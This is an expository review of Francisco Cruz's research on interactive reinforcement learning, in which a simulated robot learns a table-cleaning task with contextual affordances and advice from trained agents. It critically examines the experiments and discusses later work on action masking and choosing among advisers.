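# Francisco Cruz's doctoral research on interactive reinforcement learning and contextual affordances

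## The table-cleaning task and how a robot learns from advice

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In interactive reinforcement learning, a trainer, which may be a person or another program, also gives the machine advice as it learns. Francisco Cruz, a computer scientist from the Central University of Chile, spent four years working on the interactive method in Stefan Wermter's Knowledge Technology group at the University of Hamburg. The test case was a simulated robot that had to clean a table with a sponge, working around a cup in the way.

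In the dissertation *Teaching Robots With Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz (2017) asked whether "parent-like advice" and a model of the possible actions could speed up reinforcement learning. The comparison comes from developmental psychology, which describes how caregivers help an infant through a new task and give less help as the child improves. Cruz defended the dissertation in July 2017, with Wermter as adviser, after publishing parts of it in conference and journal papers from 2014 on. The dissertation abbreviates interactive reinforcement learning as IRL, which now more often stands for inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

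A learner that starts from nothing may need hundreds of attempts, which take little time in a simulator but a great deal on a physical machine. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, raised the same concern about driving and financial investment, where every trial has real consequences.

Cruz split the main question into three. The first is how a model of affordances can support a learner that also takes advice. An affordance is a relation between an object, an action and the action's effect on the object, and Cruz's contextual affordances also take the robot's current state into account. The second question is what makes one trained program a better teacher than another. The third is how much a learner gains from advice that arrives through one channel, such as speech, or through speech and gestures together.

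### The task

The robot stands at a table with a left side and a right side. Its hand starts at a third location, called home, where the sponge belongs. At first, both sides are dirty and the cup stands on one of them. To finish, the robot must clean both sides, return the sponge to home and empty its hand there. It cannot clean the spot where the cup stands, so it has to move the cup.

Seven actions are open to it at every step. Some of them can ruin the task, depending on the circumstances.

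| Action | Effect | When it ruins the task |
|---|---|---|
| Get | Picks up the object at the hand's location | The hand already holds the other object |
| Drop | Puts down the object in the hand | The sponge lands on the table, or the cup lands at home |
| Go left, go right, go home | Moves the hand and whatever it holds | Never |
| Clean | Cleans the side under the hand, if the hand holds the sponge | The hand is at home, or the cup is at the same location |
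| Abort | Returns to the starting position | Never |

If the cup starts on the left, the shortest solution takes 15 actions. The robot first gets the sponge, goes right, cleans, goes home and drops the sponge (five actions). With its hand free, it goes left, gets the cup, goes right and drops the cup on the clean side (four actions). It then goes home, gets the sponge again, goes left, cleans, goes home and drops the sponge (six actions). The robot can also move the cup before it cleans anything, but it later has to carry the cup back, so this route takes at least 20 actions under the rules above. Both routes count as success.

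An episode is one attempt at the task, and it can fail at almost any point. Cruz calls a situation a failed state if no sequence of actions leads from it to the goal. If the robot drops the sponge on the table instead of at home, it has lost the sponge. If it cleans where the cup stands, it may shatter the cup. Entering a failed state ends the episode, and the robot starts again. At the start, only one of the seven actions (cleaning) leads to a failed state, but when the robot holds the sponge above the cup, three do (getting, dropping and cleaning).

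Four variables describe a state of the task: what the hand holds, where the hand is, where the cup is, and which sides are clean. The sponge's position needs no variable because the sponge is either in the hand or at home; if it is anywhere else, the task has already failed. These variables yield 53 regular states, from which success is still possible. Fifteen of these have both sides dirty. The hand is empty in six (three hand positions times two cup positions), holds the sponge in another six, and holds the cup in three, since the cup then moves with it. The same 15 recur when only the left side is clean and when only the right side is clean, for 45 in all. Once both sides are clean, the robot is still holding the sponge, which adds six states. The last two are final states, one for each side where the cup may stand. *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual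 Affordances* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of part of this work, uses 46 states and groups the actions into four kinds (get, drop, go and clean), with the same 15-action minimum.

The robot had to learn only the right order of actions. Existing routines in the V-REP simulator controlled its arm and grasping.

### Learning from reward

At each step the learner observes its state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. In the cleaning task, the reward is 1 for reaching a final state, −1 for entering a failed state, and −0.01 for every other step. The small penalty discourages detours and loops. A perfect episode takes fifteen actions and earns 0.86, the sum of fourteen rewards of −0.01 and a final reward of 1. The 20-action route earns at most 0.81, and a learner that succeeds only on its 101st action ends with zero.

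A policy is a rule that tells the learner which action to take in each state. To find a good policy, the learner keeps an estimate of the action value, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. This is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and continues from there, with later rewards counting less than earlier ones. The learner does not need to remember earlier steps, because in this task the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

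Cruz used a standard method called SARSA to improve these estimates. The name lists what goes into each correction: a state, an action, the reward, the next state and the next action. After every step the learner applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where *r* is the reward just received and *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. The expression in brackets is the error: the reward plus the estimated value of what comes next, minus what the learner had expected. The learning rate α, set to 0.3, fixes how much of the error the learner corrects at once. The discount factor γ, set to 0.9, shrinks future rewards by a tenth per step, so that from the first action of a perfect episode the final reward of 1 counts for only about 0.23.

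All action values start as random numbers between 0 and 1, so a ruinous action can start with as high a value as a useful one. Suppose cleaning on top of the cup starts at 0.5 in some state. The learner tries it, receives a reward of −1, and the episode ends, so the value falls to 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.5) = 0.05. A second try lowers it to about −0.27. This correction applies only to that state. If the other side of the table is already clean, the same action has a separate random value, and the learner has to repeat the mistake to learn that the action is bad there too. Learning from success is also slow. The first success raises the value of only the last action, and the gain reaches earlier actions gradually over further visits.

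The learner takes the action with the highest value nine times out of ten and picks an action at random the rest of the time, in case there is a better one. This exploration is risky in a task where one wrong move can end the attempt. Even a learner that has found the best sequence gets through 15 steps without a random pick in only about one episode in five.

SARSA accounts for the harm random actions can do, because its corrections use the action the learner will actually take next, even if that action is random. In a textbook comparison that Cruz retells, a learner had to cross a grid beside a cliff, with a penalty of 100 for stepping off. SARSA learned a longer route away from the edge. Q-learning, a related method whose corrections always use the next action it estimates to be best, learned a shorter, riskier route.

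### Learning from advice

A trainer can intervene in this process at two points. In reward shaping, the trainer changes the reward to tell the learner how good or bad its last action was. In policy shaping, as Cruz uses the term, the trainer replaces the action the learner was about to take.

In most early work on human trainers, the person gave the learner rewards. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built such learners in the mid-2000s and later added an undo function, which made the learner return to its previous state after negative feedback. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had the learner model the person's rewards and choose the action it predicted the person would reward most. On the game Tetris, their program cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned alone.

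Rewards from people are hard to put into numbers, though. Is "that's right" worth 1 point or 100? In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, compared several methods on small versions of two video games, and found that the best conversion for reward shaping was 100 points in Pac-Man and 1 point in Frogger. Their alternative was to stop converting. They treated each "right" or "wrong" as a label on the action itself, that is, as evidence about what the trainer believes the best policy to be. If a label is correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, then the probability that the action is a good one is

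C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

If labels are correct 80% of the time, an action with two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones has about a 94% chance of being right. The program then combines the policy it infers from the labels with the one it has learned from experience.

A simulated trainer supplied the labels in their tests. Scores were scaled so that 0 represented a learner without help and 1 the maximum possible reward. With constant, error-free feedback, their method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while reward shaping scored 0.54 and 0.11. The advantage was less clear with a more ordinary trainer who commented half the time and was right in 80% of cases. Their method still led in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it scored 0.13 and reward shaping 0.17, a difference well within the variation between runs.

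Cruz took the name policy shaping from this work, along with two settings for the trainer (how often it gives feedback and how often the feedback is right). His mechanism is simpler and more forceful. Griffith and colleagues had the trainer comment on an action after the learner had performed it, and the learner weighed the comments. Cruz's trainer names an action beforehand, and the basic version of the learner performs it. In each step the learner first chooses its next action as usual. If the trainer gives advice, the advised action replaces that choice, both in the SARSA correction and in what the robot then does. The reward still comes from the task alone. The learner keeps no record that an action came from the trainer, so good advice has a lasting effect only through the rewards that follow it. Bad advice can lead straight into a failed state.

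Cruz chose to have advice replace the robot's actions rather than adjust its rewards because ordinary people will train household robots, and people do not use rewards the way the mathematics requires. Thomaz and Breazeal had found that people's rewards mix judgments of what the robot has just done with hopes for what it will do next. A robot that treats every reward as a judgment of past actions will then credit the wrong action. An instruction such as "go left" avoids this confusion because it names the action, but it is a more complicated signal than a number, and the robot has to recognise it correctly before acting on it. The argument is strong for human trainers but matters much less when the trainer is a program, as it was in the first experiments with advice, because a program can give rewards that refer strictly to the past.

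Cruz also wanted the trainer to intervene as rarely as possible. With advice at every step, the learner would only copy correct answers, which is supervised learning, and would learn little by trial and error.

Cruz ran three kinds of experiments, all in simulation. In the first, a learner worked alone, with or without contextual affordances to rule out actions that would ruin the task. In the second, a program that had already learned to clean the table advised a new learner. In the third, the advice came from recordings of human speech and gestures, so no person watched the robot and corrected it as it learned.

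## Simulations of a robot learning alone, with and without contextual affordances

The contextual affordances that Cruz gave to some of the unadvised learners grew out of an idea from psychology.

### From Gibson's affordances to contextual affordances

The psychologist James Gibson coined "affordance" for what things offer an observer, "for good or ill". A cup affords grasping, and a sofa affords sitting. An affordance is a relation between the object and the observer, and it exists whether or not the observer notices it. Gibson gave many examples but no formal definition, and in 2017 Cruz found that psychologists still disagreed markedly about how to define the term.

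Roboticists needed something a program could compute. Montesano and colleagues (2008) supplied the triple of object, action and effect that Cruz started from:

effect = f(object, action)

A robot that has learned this relation can predict what an action will do to an object. It can also infer which action or object would produce a desired effect.

The triple leaves out the robot's own situation. Cruz and colleagues give the example of a cup and two dice. The cup affords grasping, but a robot with a die in each hand cannot grasp it until it puts one down. In their account the affordance still exists and is only temporarily unavailable. The formula cannot express this, because the same object and action always give the same effect. Kammer and colleagues (2011) had already proposed "situated affordances", which take account of changes in the object's surroundings, but they reported no application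 or results. Cruz added the changing state of the agent:

effect = f(state, object, action)

This is a contextual affordance. The state in the cleaning task covers the whole scene, so the function amounts to a transition model, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the next state for every state and action.

### How the learner rules out actions

Cruz used the function as a filter on the learner's choices. At every step:

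1. The program feeds the current state into a neural network together with each of the seven actions in turn.
2. For each action, the network returns either a predicted next state or a signal that the action leads to a failed state.
3. The program removes the failing actions from the list.
4. The learner chooses among the remaining actions in the usual way.

The rest of SARSA stays the same. For instance, when the robot is holding the sponge above the cup, it can only move its hand or abort. The robot also picks its random actions from the shortened list, so exploration can waste time but cannot make the task fail.

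The dissertation's network has 20 inputs, 30 hidden units and 13 outputs. Three inputs represent what the hand holds, three where the hand is, three where the cup is, four the combinations of clean and dirty sides, and seven the actions. One input in each group is 1 and the rest are 0. No inputs represent the object, because the hand's position and contents determine which object an action concerns. The outputs represent the next state in the same way, except that all zeros mean a failed state. Cruz trained the network on 371 examples before the robot began to learn the task.

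The network in the journal version had hidden layers of 46 and 8 units. Its inputs were one code number for the state and another for the action and object together, and its single output was the number of the next state, or −1 for failure. In *Learning Contextual Affordances with an Associative Neural Architecture* (2016), Cruz, Parisi and Wermter tried a single artificial neuron that works with complex numbers. Their earlier workshop version, described in *Contextual Affordances for Action-Effect Prediction in a Robotic-Cleaning Task*, had needed three neurons. The single neuron turns 21 inputs into a point on a plane, which the program rounds to a fine grid and matches to the nearest known state. After ten passes through 368 examples, it classified all of them correctly. Cruz put the complex-valued design in an appendix of his dissertation and did not use it in the learning experiments.

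### Results over 100 runs

In the first test, described in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback and Affordances* (2014), Cruz, Magg and colleagues programmed the forbidden actions by hand, without a network, to see whether affordances were worth learning. The 2016 journal paper replaced the hand-made list with a trained network and also changed two of the learner's settings. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

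| | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the affordances | Programmed by hand | Neural network |
| Penalty per step | None | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Success without affordances | About 4%, according to the 2016 paper | About 35% by episode 1,000 |
| Success with affordances | 100% | 100% |
| Episodes until behaviour was stable, with affordances | Fewer than 150 | Fewer than 100 |

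Cruz and colleagues credited the step penalty with the rise from 4% to 35%, but they had also tripled the learning rate and did not test the two changes separately. The 4% figure does not appear in the 2014 paper, which reports that plain learning climbed to about 40% after some 4,000 episodes. The new settings seem to have made plain learning much faster without raising the level it eventually reached.

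In 2016 the average reward of the learner without affordances started at −1 because it failed almost at once. The reward fell a little further over the first 600 episodes and then rose to about −0.4. It probably dipped because learners that had learned to avoid the nearest mistakes wandered for longer and accumulated step penalties before they failed. With affordances, the average reward in the first episode was −0.0024, which corresponds to about 101 actions. About 60 episodes later the learner was close to the minimum of 15 actions, and its reward had passed 0.8. Within 100 episodes it needed fewer than 20 actions.

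Random exploration explains only part of the plain learner's low success rate. Under Cruz's transition rules, exactly one of the seven actions ruins the task at each step of the shortest route. A learner that knew the route but still chose a random action 10% of the time would therefore get through 15 steps without ruining the task in about 80% of attempts. The plain learner's 35% success rate suggests that fewer than half of the runs had mastered the task by episode 1,000.

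Counting episodes also overstates the advantage of learning with affordances. Episodes with affordances cannot end in failure, so the early ones are very long. In the 2014 study, the first 49 took about 5,450 actions, an average of 111 each, while a learner without affordances uses only a few actions in an episode where it fails immediately. On a physical robot, training time depends on the number of actions. The gap in success rates is still large, but the time saved is smaller than a comparison of 100 episodes with 1,000 suggests.

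The dissertation reports the same results, including the −0.0024, but gives a different number of states and describes a different network. The two texts probably report the same experiment, so their agreement is not evidence that the results were replicated.

### What the network had already seen

The network had evidently seen every action in every state before the robot started learning, because the 371 training examples equal 53 regular states times seven actions. Similarly, the 368 examples for the single neuron equal 46 states times eight combinations of action and object or location. In that case, Cruz and colleagues state that the data covered "all possible states together with actions and objects".

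The network had seen every case during training, so the experiment cannot show that it generalises. It worked as a lookup table, and Cruz calls it an associative memory. Success in every episode follows from the design, because the robot cannot fail if the table is correct, and each episode continues until the robot reaches the goal. The experiment measured only how quickly the robot found a short route.

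The robot did not need to search for a solution by trial and error. The table lists the next state for every harmless action, so an ordinary planning program could have traced all the routes from the start and returned the 15-action solution before the robot moved. Cruz does not draw this inference. The learner used the table only to see which actions fail and ignored the next states it listed for the others. The result is good evidence that a learner gains a great deal from knowing which actions cause failure, but it provides little evidence of how much experience a robot would need to discover those actions itself.

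Cruz conceded part of this in his dissertation, where he writes that a fair comparison requires information about failed states to be available first, and that otherwise the robot must learn it as it goes. Some of the network's data came from an earlier run of plain learning, whose episodes are not included in the count of 100.

Under the transition rules, 67 of the state–action pairs the robot could try before reaching the goal ruin the task. A robot that remembered each mistake and never repeated it would therefore fail at most 67 times. The learner without affordances failed in at least 650 of its 1,000 episodes because it kept repeating mistakes. So a robot with affordances might well do better in a fair comparison too, at least in a simulator where the same action always has the same result.

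Cruz also replied that the transition rules extend to larger tables, which is true because they depend only on what the hand holds and whether the hand is at home or at the cup. The trained network, however, has inputs for exactly three locations and would have to be rebuilt for a fourth. Cruz did not try a network whose inputs describe those relations directly. Such a network would have to handle only eight situations, or 56 combinations with the seven actions, on a table of any size, and only 11 of the 56 ruin the task.

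Recent theory supports the idea that the loss from mistakes depends on how well they generalise. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) studied a learner that must discover which actions are invalid while it acts, and whose episode ends whenever it tries one, in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*. They assumed that validity depends on a weighted sum of *d* known features of the state and action, and that every attempt reveals the exact sum. Under these assumptions, a learner that never takes an action it could have known to be invalid makes at most *d* mistakes. If an episode has *H* steps, each with a reward of at most 1, the worst-case loss over *T* episodes lies between (*H*/4) · min(*T*, *d* − 1) and *H* · min(*T*, *d*). When every state–action pair has its own feature, as in a lookup table, *d* is the number of pairs. Shared features, such as "holding the sponge above the cup", keep *d* small.

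### Larger tables and learned masks

Cruz returned to the problem in 2024. Ye, Sandoval and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Affordances for Safe Exploration in Robotic Scenarios*, with Cruz as a co-author, turned the table into a grid of cells with a sponge, a cup and a robot arm. They kept SARSA, the rewards and the learning settings of 2016. A table with three cells in a row has 1,536 states in their encoding, and one with six has 98,304. (These totals are inflated, because some of the codes carry no information.)

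Each learner trained for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. On the six-cell table, the learner without affordances never learned the task, while the learner with them reached an average reward of 0.75. On three cells, the learner with affordances was succeeding almost every time in fewer than 100 episodes. On the larger tables, its average reward was still stuck at about 0.75 when training ended.

Knowing which actions lead to failure therefore still helps on a larger table, and may help even more. The robot still did not learn to identify those actions itself. Ye and colleagues generated the information artificially, with 90% accuracy, and used it to filter only the exploratory actions. They left open what it would take to gather the data.

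Other groups have since had robots or programs gather such knowledge. In *Learning Affordances from Interactive Exploration using an Object-level Map* (2025), a simulated agent learns to explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently, and the data it collects train a model of what that particular robot can do with the objects. *Manipulate-to-Navigate* (2025) skips this stage by taking its affordance map from a visual foundation model, a large network already trained on images, and uses the map to speed up reinforcement learning. *DORA* (2025) uses affordances to filter constraints and shape rewards for robot hands with many joints. All three deal with what a robot sees, whereas Cruz's learner received a perfect description of the scene in four variables.

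Outside robotics, researchers usually use the term "action masking" for removing invalid actions. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, justified it mathematically for methods that directly adjust a neural network's action probabilities. In their tests, masking mattered more as the number of invalid actions grew.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why such networks do badly without masks. In its example, an agent must walk down a corridor to a staircase. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. Because the network uses the same parameters everywhere, the probability also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. With *n* actions, the probability at the staircase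 is at most e^(−K)/n, where *K* is the total suppression over all training steps so far. Cruz's plain learner had the opposite problem, because nothing it learned in one state carried over to another, even where that would have helped.

A program trained with masks never learns to recognise invalid actions, so it fails when the masks are removed. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained their network to predict which actions are valid from what the agent observes, while true masks still blocked invalid actions during training. When they then replaced the true masks with the network's predictions, the score fell only from 43.9 to 43.2, about 2%. This is close to what Cruz wanted from a learned affordance model, and the tests used games much more complicated than the cleaning task. But somebody still had to supply the correct masks during training.

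### When the model is wrong

The filter in Cruz's algorithm can make two kinds of mistake, with very different consequences. If the network wrongly permits an action that ruins the task, the robot may try it and fail. A physical robot may break a cup the first time, but ordinary learning gradually corrects the mistake.

If the network wrongly rules out a useful action, the robot never tries it and so never receives evidence that the network is wrong. The robot can often reach the goal another way. But only two of the 371 pairs lead to the goal: dropping the sponge at home when both sides are clean, with the cup on the left or on the right. If the network ruled out both, the robot would keep moving indefinitely without finishing, because Cruz's algorithm doesn't limit the length of an episode.

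Zabounidis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about actions that are rarely valid but essential, such as opening a door. They argue that errors on these actions can block the task, while errors on common movements matter little. They therefore weighted the training of their predictor by how much each error would change the agent's behaviour. Without true masks, this worked twice as well as a standard weighting that ignores those effects.

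Designers can also forbid useful actions on purpose. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes a storage system with several lanes. One mask removes impossible actions, such as retrieving from an empty lane. Two more enforce provably optimal choices. A fourth enforces a rule of thumb for storing goods that seems reasonable but is unproven. If the rule is wrong in some state, the learner cannot discover the better action there.

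Learned models run the same risk when they are trained on little data. In *Planning with affordances* (2025), an agent tries actions on an object and passes what it learns to a planner. If an action never succeeds during training, the system treats it as impossible with that object. A few badly executed attempts could therefore permanently rule out an action that is possible. The learner that Reboul and colleagues describe instead excludes an action only when its observations prove the action invalid. It makes mistakes as a result, but it can choose when to make them, and trying a doubtful action near the end of an episode risks less reward than trying it at the start.

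## Simulations with a trained agent as adviser

Contextual affordances let a learner avoid actions that ruin the task, but it still has to find out which of the other actions lead to a clean table. In their second kind of experiment, Cruz and colleagues used an already trained program as the trainer instead of a person because it gave them better control over the advice. They could set how often the trainer gave advice and how often the advice was bad, and they could run each setting 100 times, which would exhaust a human trainer.

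### How the trainer gives advice

The probability of feedback, L, is the chance that the trainer replaces the learner's chosen action at a given step. The consistency of feedback, C, is the chance that the advice is good. When the trainer intervenes, with probability C it advises the action with the highest value in its own action values for the current state, and otherwise the action with the lowest.

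Bad advice is therefore the action the trainer rates worst, which is a more severe error than most human mistakes. The quality of good advice depends on how accurate the trainer's own values are. In states the trainer never visited during training, those values are still the initial random numbers, so its advice is a guess even at C = 1.

### Advice when no action can ruin the task

In the 2016 journal paper, the affordance network removed actions that would lead to failure from the choices of both the learner and the trainer, so even the worst advice could only waste time.

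Cruz and colleagues first kept the advice perfect (C = 1) and varied L from 0.1 to 0.9. In 2014 they had tried only L = 0.3. Advice shortened the early episodes, and the gain was clear once L reached 0.3. After 50 episodes, however, every learner averaged a reward above 0.8, with or without a trainer.

Some of the early gain came directly from the trainer's advice rather than from learning, because Cruz and colleagues counted actions while the trainer was still advising. At L = 0.9 the trainer picks nine actions out of ten, so the robot would clean the table quickly even if it learned nothing.

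Another experiment comes closer to separating the two effects. Cruz and colleagues imitated a tiring trainer by cutting L by 5% after every episode. A trainer that starts at L = 0.9 then advises at about half of the steps after 12 episodes and at a quarter after 25. The number of actions per episode rose after the first few episodes, as the learner tried poor actions that the trainer would earlier have overruled, but it was falling again after about 25 episodes. The learner mastered the task, but its first scores had partly reflected the trainer's skill.

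In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk without information about its own horizontal speed. The robot earned about 2,500 points per episode with a trainer's advice and about 1,400 when it walked without advice.

Cruz and colleagues then fixed L at 0.5 and varied C from 0.1 to 0.9. When C was below about 0.5, the learner progressed more slowly than it would have alone, although it still learned the task eventually. When C was above 0.5, it started faster. At every value of C, its final reward was lower than the unadvised learner's.

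The final reward was probably lower because the bad advice never stopped. At C = 0.9, the trainer still imposes the worst harmless action on 5% of all steps. It also overrides half of the learner's random actions, reducing them from 10% of steps to 5%. An advised learner that has mastered the task therefore deviates from what it has learned about as often as an unadvised one, but half of those deviations are the worst harmless action instead of a random one. The lower reward does not show that the advised learner had learned less. A test with the trainer switched off would have shown whether it had.

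### Which trained agent makes the best trainer

In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, first published in 2018, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) tested the obvious choice of trainer, the agent that earns the most reward. They did not use contextual affordances, so both learning and advice could end in failure. They had 100 agents each learn the task alone for 3,000 episodes and treated all of them as candidate trainers.

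The agents differed mainly in their routes. Some specialised in the short route, cleaning the free side of the table first, and some in the long route, moving the cup first. Others, which Cruz and colleagues called polymaths, used both about equally. The comparison used one agent of each type.

| Agent | Average reward per episode | Average visits per state | Standard deviation of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
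| Short-route specialist | 0.111 | 1,121 | 1,571 |
| Long-route specialist | −0.178 | 1,561 | 1,629 |
| Polymath | −0.004 | 1,308 | 948 |

Path length explains only a small part of the short-route specialist's higher reward, although Cruz and colleagues attributed the difference to its shorter path. The visit counts imply that the long-route specialist took about eight more actions per episode, and the resulting step penalties account for 0.08 of the 0.29 gap in reward between the two. Most of the rest must come from failures. The figures imply success rates of roughly 65% for the short-route specialist, 61% for the polymath and 54% for the long-route specialist.

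Cruz and colleagues then gave 100 new learners advice from the short-route specialist and another 100 advice from the polymath. The specialist's learners earned slightly more reward than learners without advice, but the difference had almost disappeared after 400 episodes. Reward rose faster and reached a higher level among learners advised by the polymath. These learners also differed less from one another in how often they visited each state.

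The specialist taught worse because it had never visited some of the states that its learners reached, while the polymath had visited every state. When a learner took the long route instead of the specialist's usual one, the specialist had no basis for preferring one action to another but advised it anyway. Of the 357 combinations of action and unfinished state, 67 ruin the task, so a random choice would ruin it about 19% of the time on average.

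From this, Cruz and colleagues derived a rule for choosing a trainer: take the agent with the smallest standard deviation of visits across states,

T* = argmin σᵢ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation for agent *i*. Taken literally, the rule can pick a useless trainer. An agent that failed on its first action in all 3,000 episodes would have visited only the two starting states, about 1,500 times each. Its standard deviation would be roughly 290, far below the polymath's 948. Cruz and colleagues write that a good trainer should also collect reward, but the formula leaves this condition out. A direct count of the states in which the trainer has learned a good action would be safer.

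The evidence for the rule is also weak, because Cruz and colleagues tested 200 learners but only two trainers. Their experiment measures the effect of those two agents and provides little evidence about the types they represent. To test the rule, they could have let all 100 candidates teach and checked whether those with more evenly spread experience had learners that earned higher rewards. The explanation is better supported than the rule, since an agent that stores a separate value for every state and action cannot give informed advice about a state it has never visited.

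Later work has not found a reliable way to choose among trainers. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025), a learner chose among five trainers for the same grid navigation task, based on the total reward recorded for each. The trainers had learned under different scoring rules. In 93% of cases, the learner chose the trainer whose rule gave only 5 points for reaching the goal, although another rule gave 100.

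Mesto and Cruz explain that trainers with small step penalties build up higher totals while the learner is still failing often. This explanation is incomplete, because the learner rarely chose a third trainer that had a smaller step penalty than the favourite (0.01 against 0.05) and a larger goal reward (10 against 5). The totals depend on the scoring rule as well as the quality of the advice, so the result is weak evidence that learners prefer cautious trainers.

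Agreement among trainers is no better as a guide. In *The Consensus Paradox*, Mesto and Cruz (2026) combined the advice of four expert trainers on a grid where the goal moved. The methods with the most agreement succeeded in 32.3% of attempts, slightly less than the 34.5% for picking a trainer at random.

### How much bad advice a learner can tolerate

In the teacher study, Cruz and colleagues added a third setting, learner obedience (O), which is the chance that the learner follows advice. At O = 0, the learner uses no advice. They compared settings over 500 episodes, starting with advice at a quarter of the steps (L = 0.25).

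With perfect advice, a learner did much better than it would have alone, even if it followed only a quarter of the advice it received, or about one piece every 16 steps. But at C = 0.75, when three in four pieces of advice were good, it did not do significantly better than alone. Finer tests showed that the benefit rose steeply, from little at C = 0.8 to nearly that of perfect advice at C = 0.95.

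Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. Suppose the learner takes the shortest route of 15 steps, follows all advice, and fails whenever the advice is bad. The last assumption is reasonable for a well-trained trainer, because every step of the route has one ruinous action and the trainer will usually have learned to give it the lowest value. The chance of at least one fatal piece of advice in an episode is then

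1 − (1 − L(1 − C))¹⁵

which gives the following results for L = 0.25.

| Consistency (C) | Chance of bad advice per step | Chance of at least one fatal error in 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.25% | 62% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 54% |
| 0.85 | 3.75% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 2.5% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 1.25% | 17% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

A learner without advice picks a ruinous action through random exploration at about 1.4% of the steps on the shortest route. At C = 0.95, bad advice adds a similar risk. At C = 0.8, the added risk is more than three times as large, and even a learner that knows the whole route would fail more often than not.

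The same formula shows why more advice does not make up for poor advice. At C = 0.75, doubling L to 0.5 raises the chance of a fatal error from 62% to 87%. In the experiments, reward at this consistency fell slightly as L rose. With perfect advice, raising L above 0.25 made little difference, presumably because the learner already had most of the help it needed.

The 2016 learner could tolerate much worse advice because its filter had removed the fatal actions. A bad instruction to move the hand away and back adds two actions and lowers the reward by 0.02. A fatal instruction turns a possible 0.86 into about −1, a loss roughly 90 times as large. This is probably why a consistency slightly above 0.5 was enough to help in 2016, while 0.8 was barely enough in the teacher study. The two studies also used different trainers and values of L, and Cruz did not run the same trainer with and without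 the filter, but these figures suggest that the filter accounts for most of the difference. If so, contextual affordances would be most valuable as protection against bad advice when a robot takes instructions from people, which speech recognition software may get wrong.

The grid experiments fit this explanation. Mesto and Cruz used the same rule for good and bad advice in a task where the goal moved every ten episodes and the learner consulted the trainer for the current goal. When the trainer always gave advice and was always right, learners succeeded in 85% of attempts. When the probabilities of giving advice and of being right were both 0.6, they succeeded in 52%. When both were 0.2, they succeeded in 18%, the same as without a trainer. The accuracy of advice had a larger effect than its frequency, as in Cruz's experiments.

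Mesto and Cruz describe 0.6 as a critical threshold for both settings. They tested values only in steps of 0.2, so the change could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. For accuracy, a threshold slightly above one half would make sense, because on a grid the learner can usually undo a wrong move. If bad advice sends it back one cell for every cell that good advice moves it forward, the advice helps only when more than half of it is good.

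When advice was poor (low C), learners that followed only a quarter of it did much better than those that followed all of it. With perfect advice, the most obedient learners did best. Cruz and colleagues conclude that obedience lets a learner suppress bad advice, but the learner in their simulation cannot tell good advice from bad, and ignoring advice at random discards both kinds in the same proportion. An obedience of 0.5 with L = 0.5 has the same effect as full obedience with L = 0.25, so the obedience tests mostly repeat the tests of L.

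Disobedience would be more useful if it depended on the situation. Cruz and colleagues suggested, as future work, that a learner could follow most advice at first, rely more on its own experience later, and return to the trainer's advice in unfamiliar states. The method of Griffith and colleagues, which combines advice with experience, already does something similar.

### When to give advice

In all these experiments the trainer chose its moments at random. A trainer with limited time could choose them better. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave a trainer a fixed number of pieces of advice and compared several ways of spending them on Pac-Man and on a driving task:

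- In early advising, the trainer advises in the first states the learner encounters until the budget runs out.
- In importance advising, it advises only where the choice of action matters. The measure is the gap between the highest and lowest action values in the trainer's table for that state.
- In mistake correcting, the learner announces its intended action, and the trainer spends advice only if the state is important and the action is wrong.

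*Agent-advising approaches in an interactive reinforcement learning scenario* (Cruz, Wuppen and colleagues, 2017) compared these three methods with random advice on the cleaning task. Mistake correcting brought the most reward and the fastest learning, which is unsurprising because it never uses advice on a learner that was about to act correctly. Torrey and Taylor had presented it as an upper bound for that reason, and because the learner needs extra communication to announce its intended actions. The announcement adds no extra step in Cruz's simulation, because the learner always chooses an action before the trainer can replace it. A physical robot would have to announce each action and wait for a reply.

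Importance advising can work poorly with specialist trainers because a state the trainer has never visited can seem important. If a trainer's values start as random numbers between 0 and 1, as in Cruz's experiments, the gap between the highest and lowest of seven values averages 0.75 before any learning. The trainer may therefore use its advice budget on guesses.

Starting values also affect how much the learner gains from advice. Torrey and Taylor found that a learner whose values start too high tries unexplored actions before it repeats an advised one, so they set the starting values low. In Cruz's simulations, the starting values averaged 0.5, but the correct value for the first action of a perfect episode is only about 0.15. His results may therefore understate how much advice can help.

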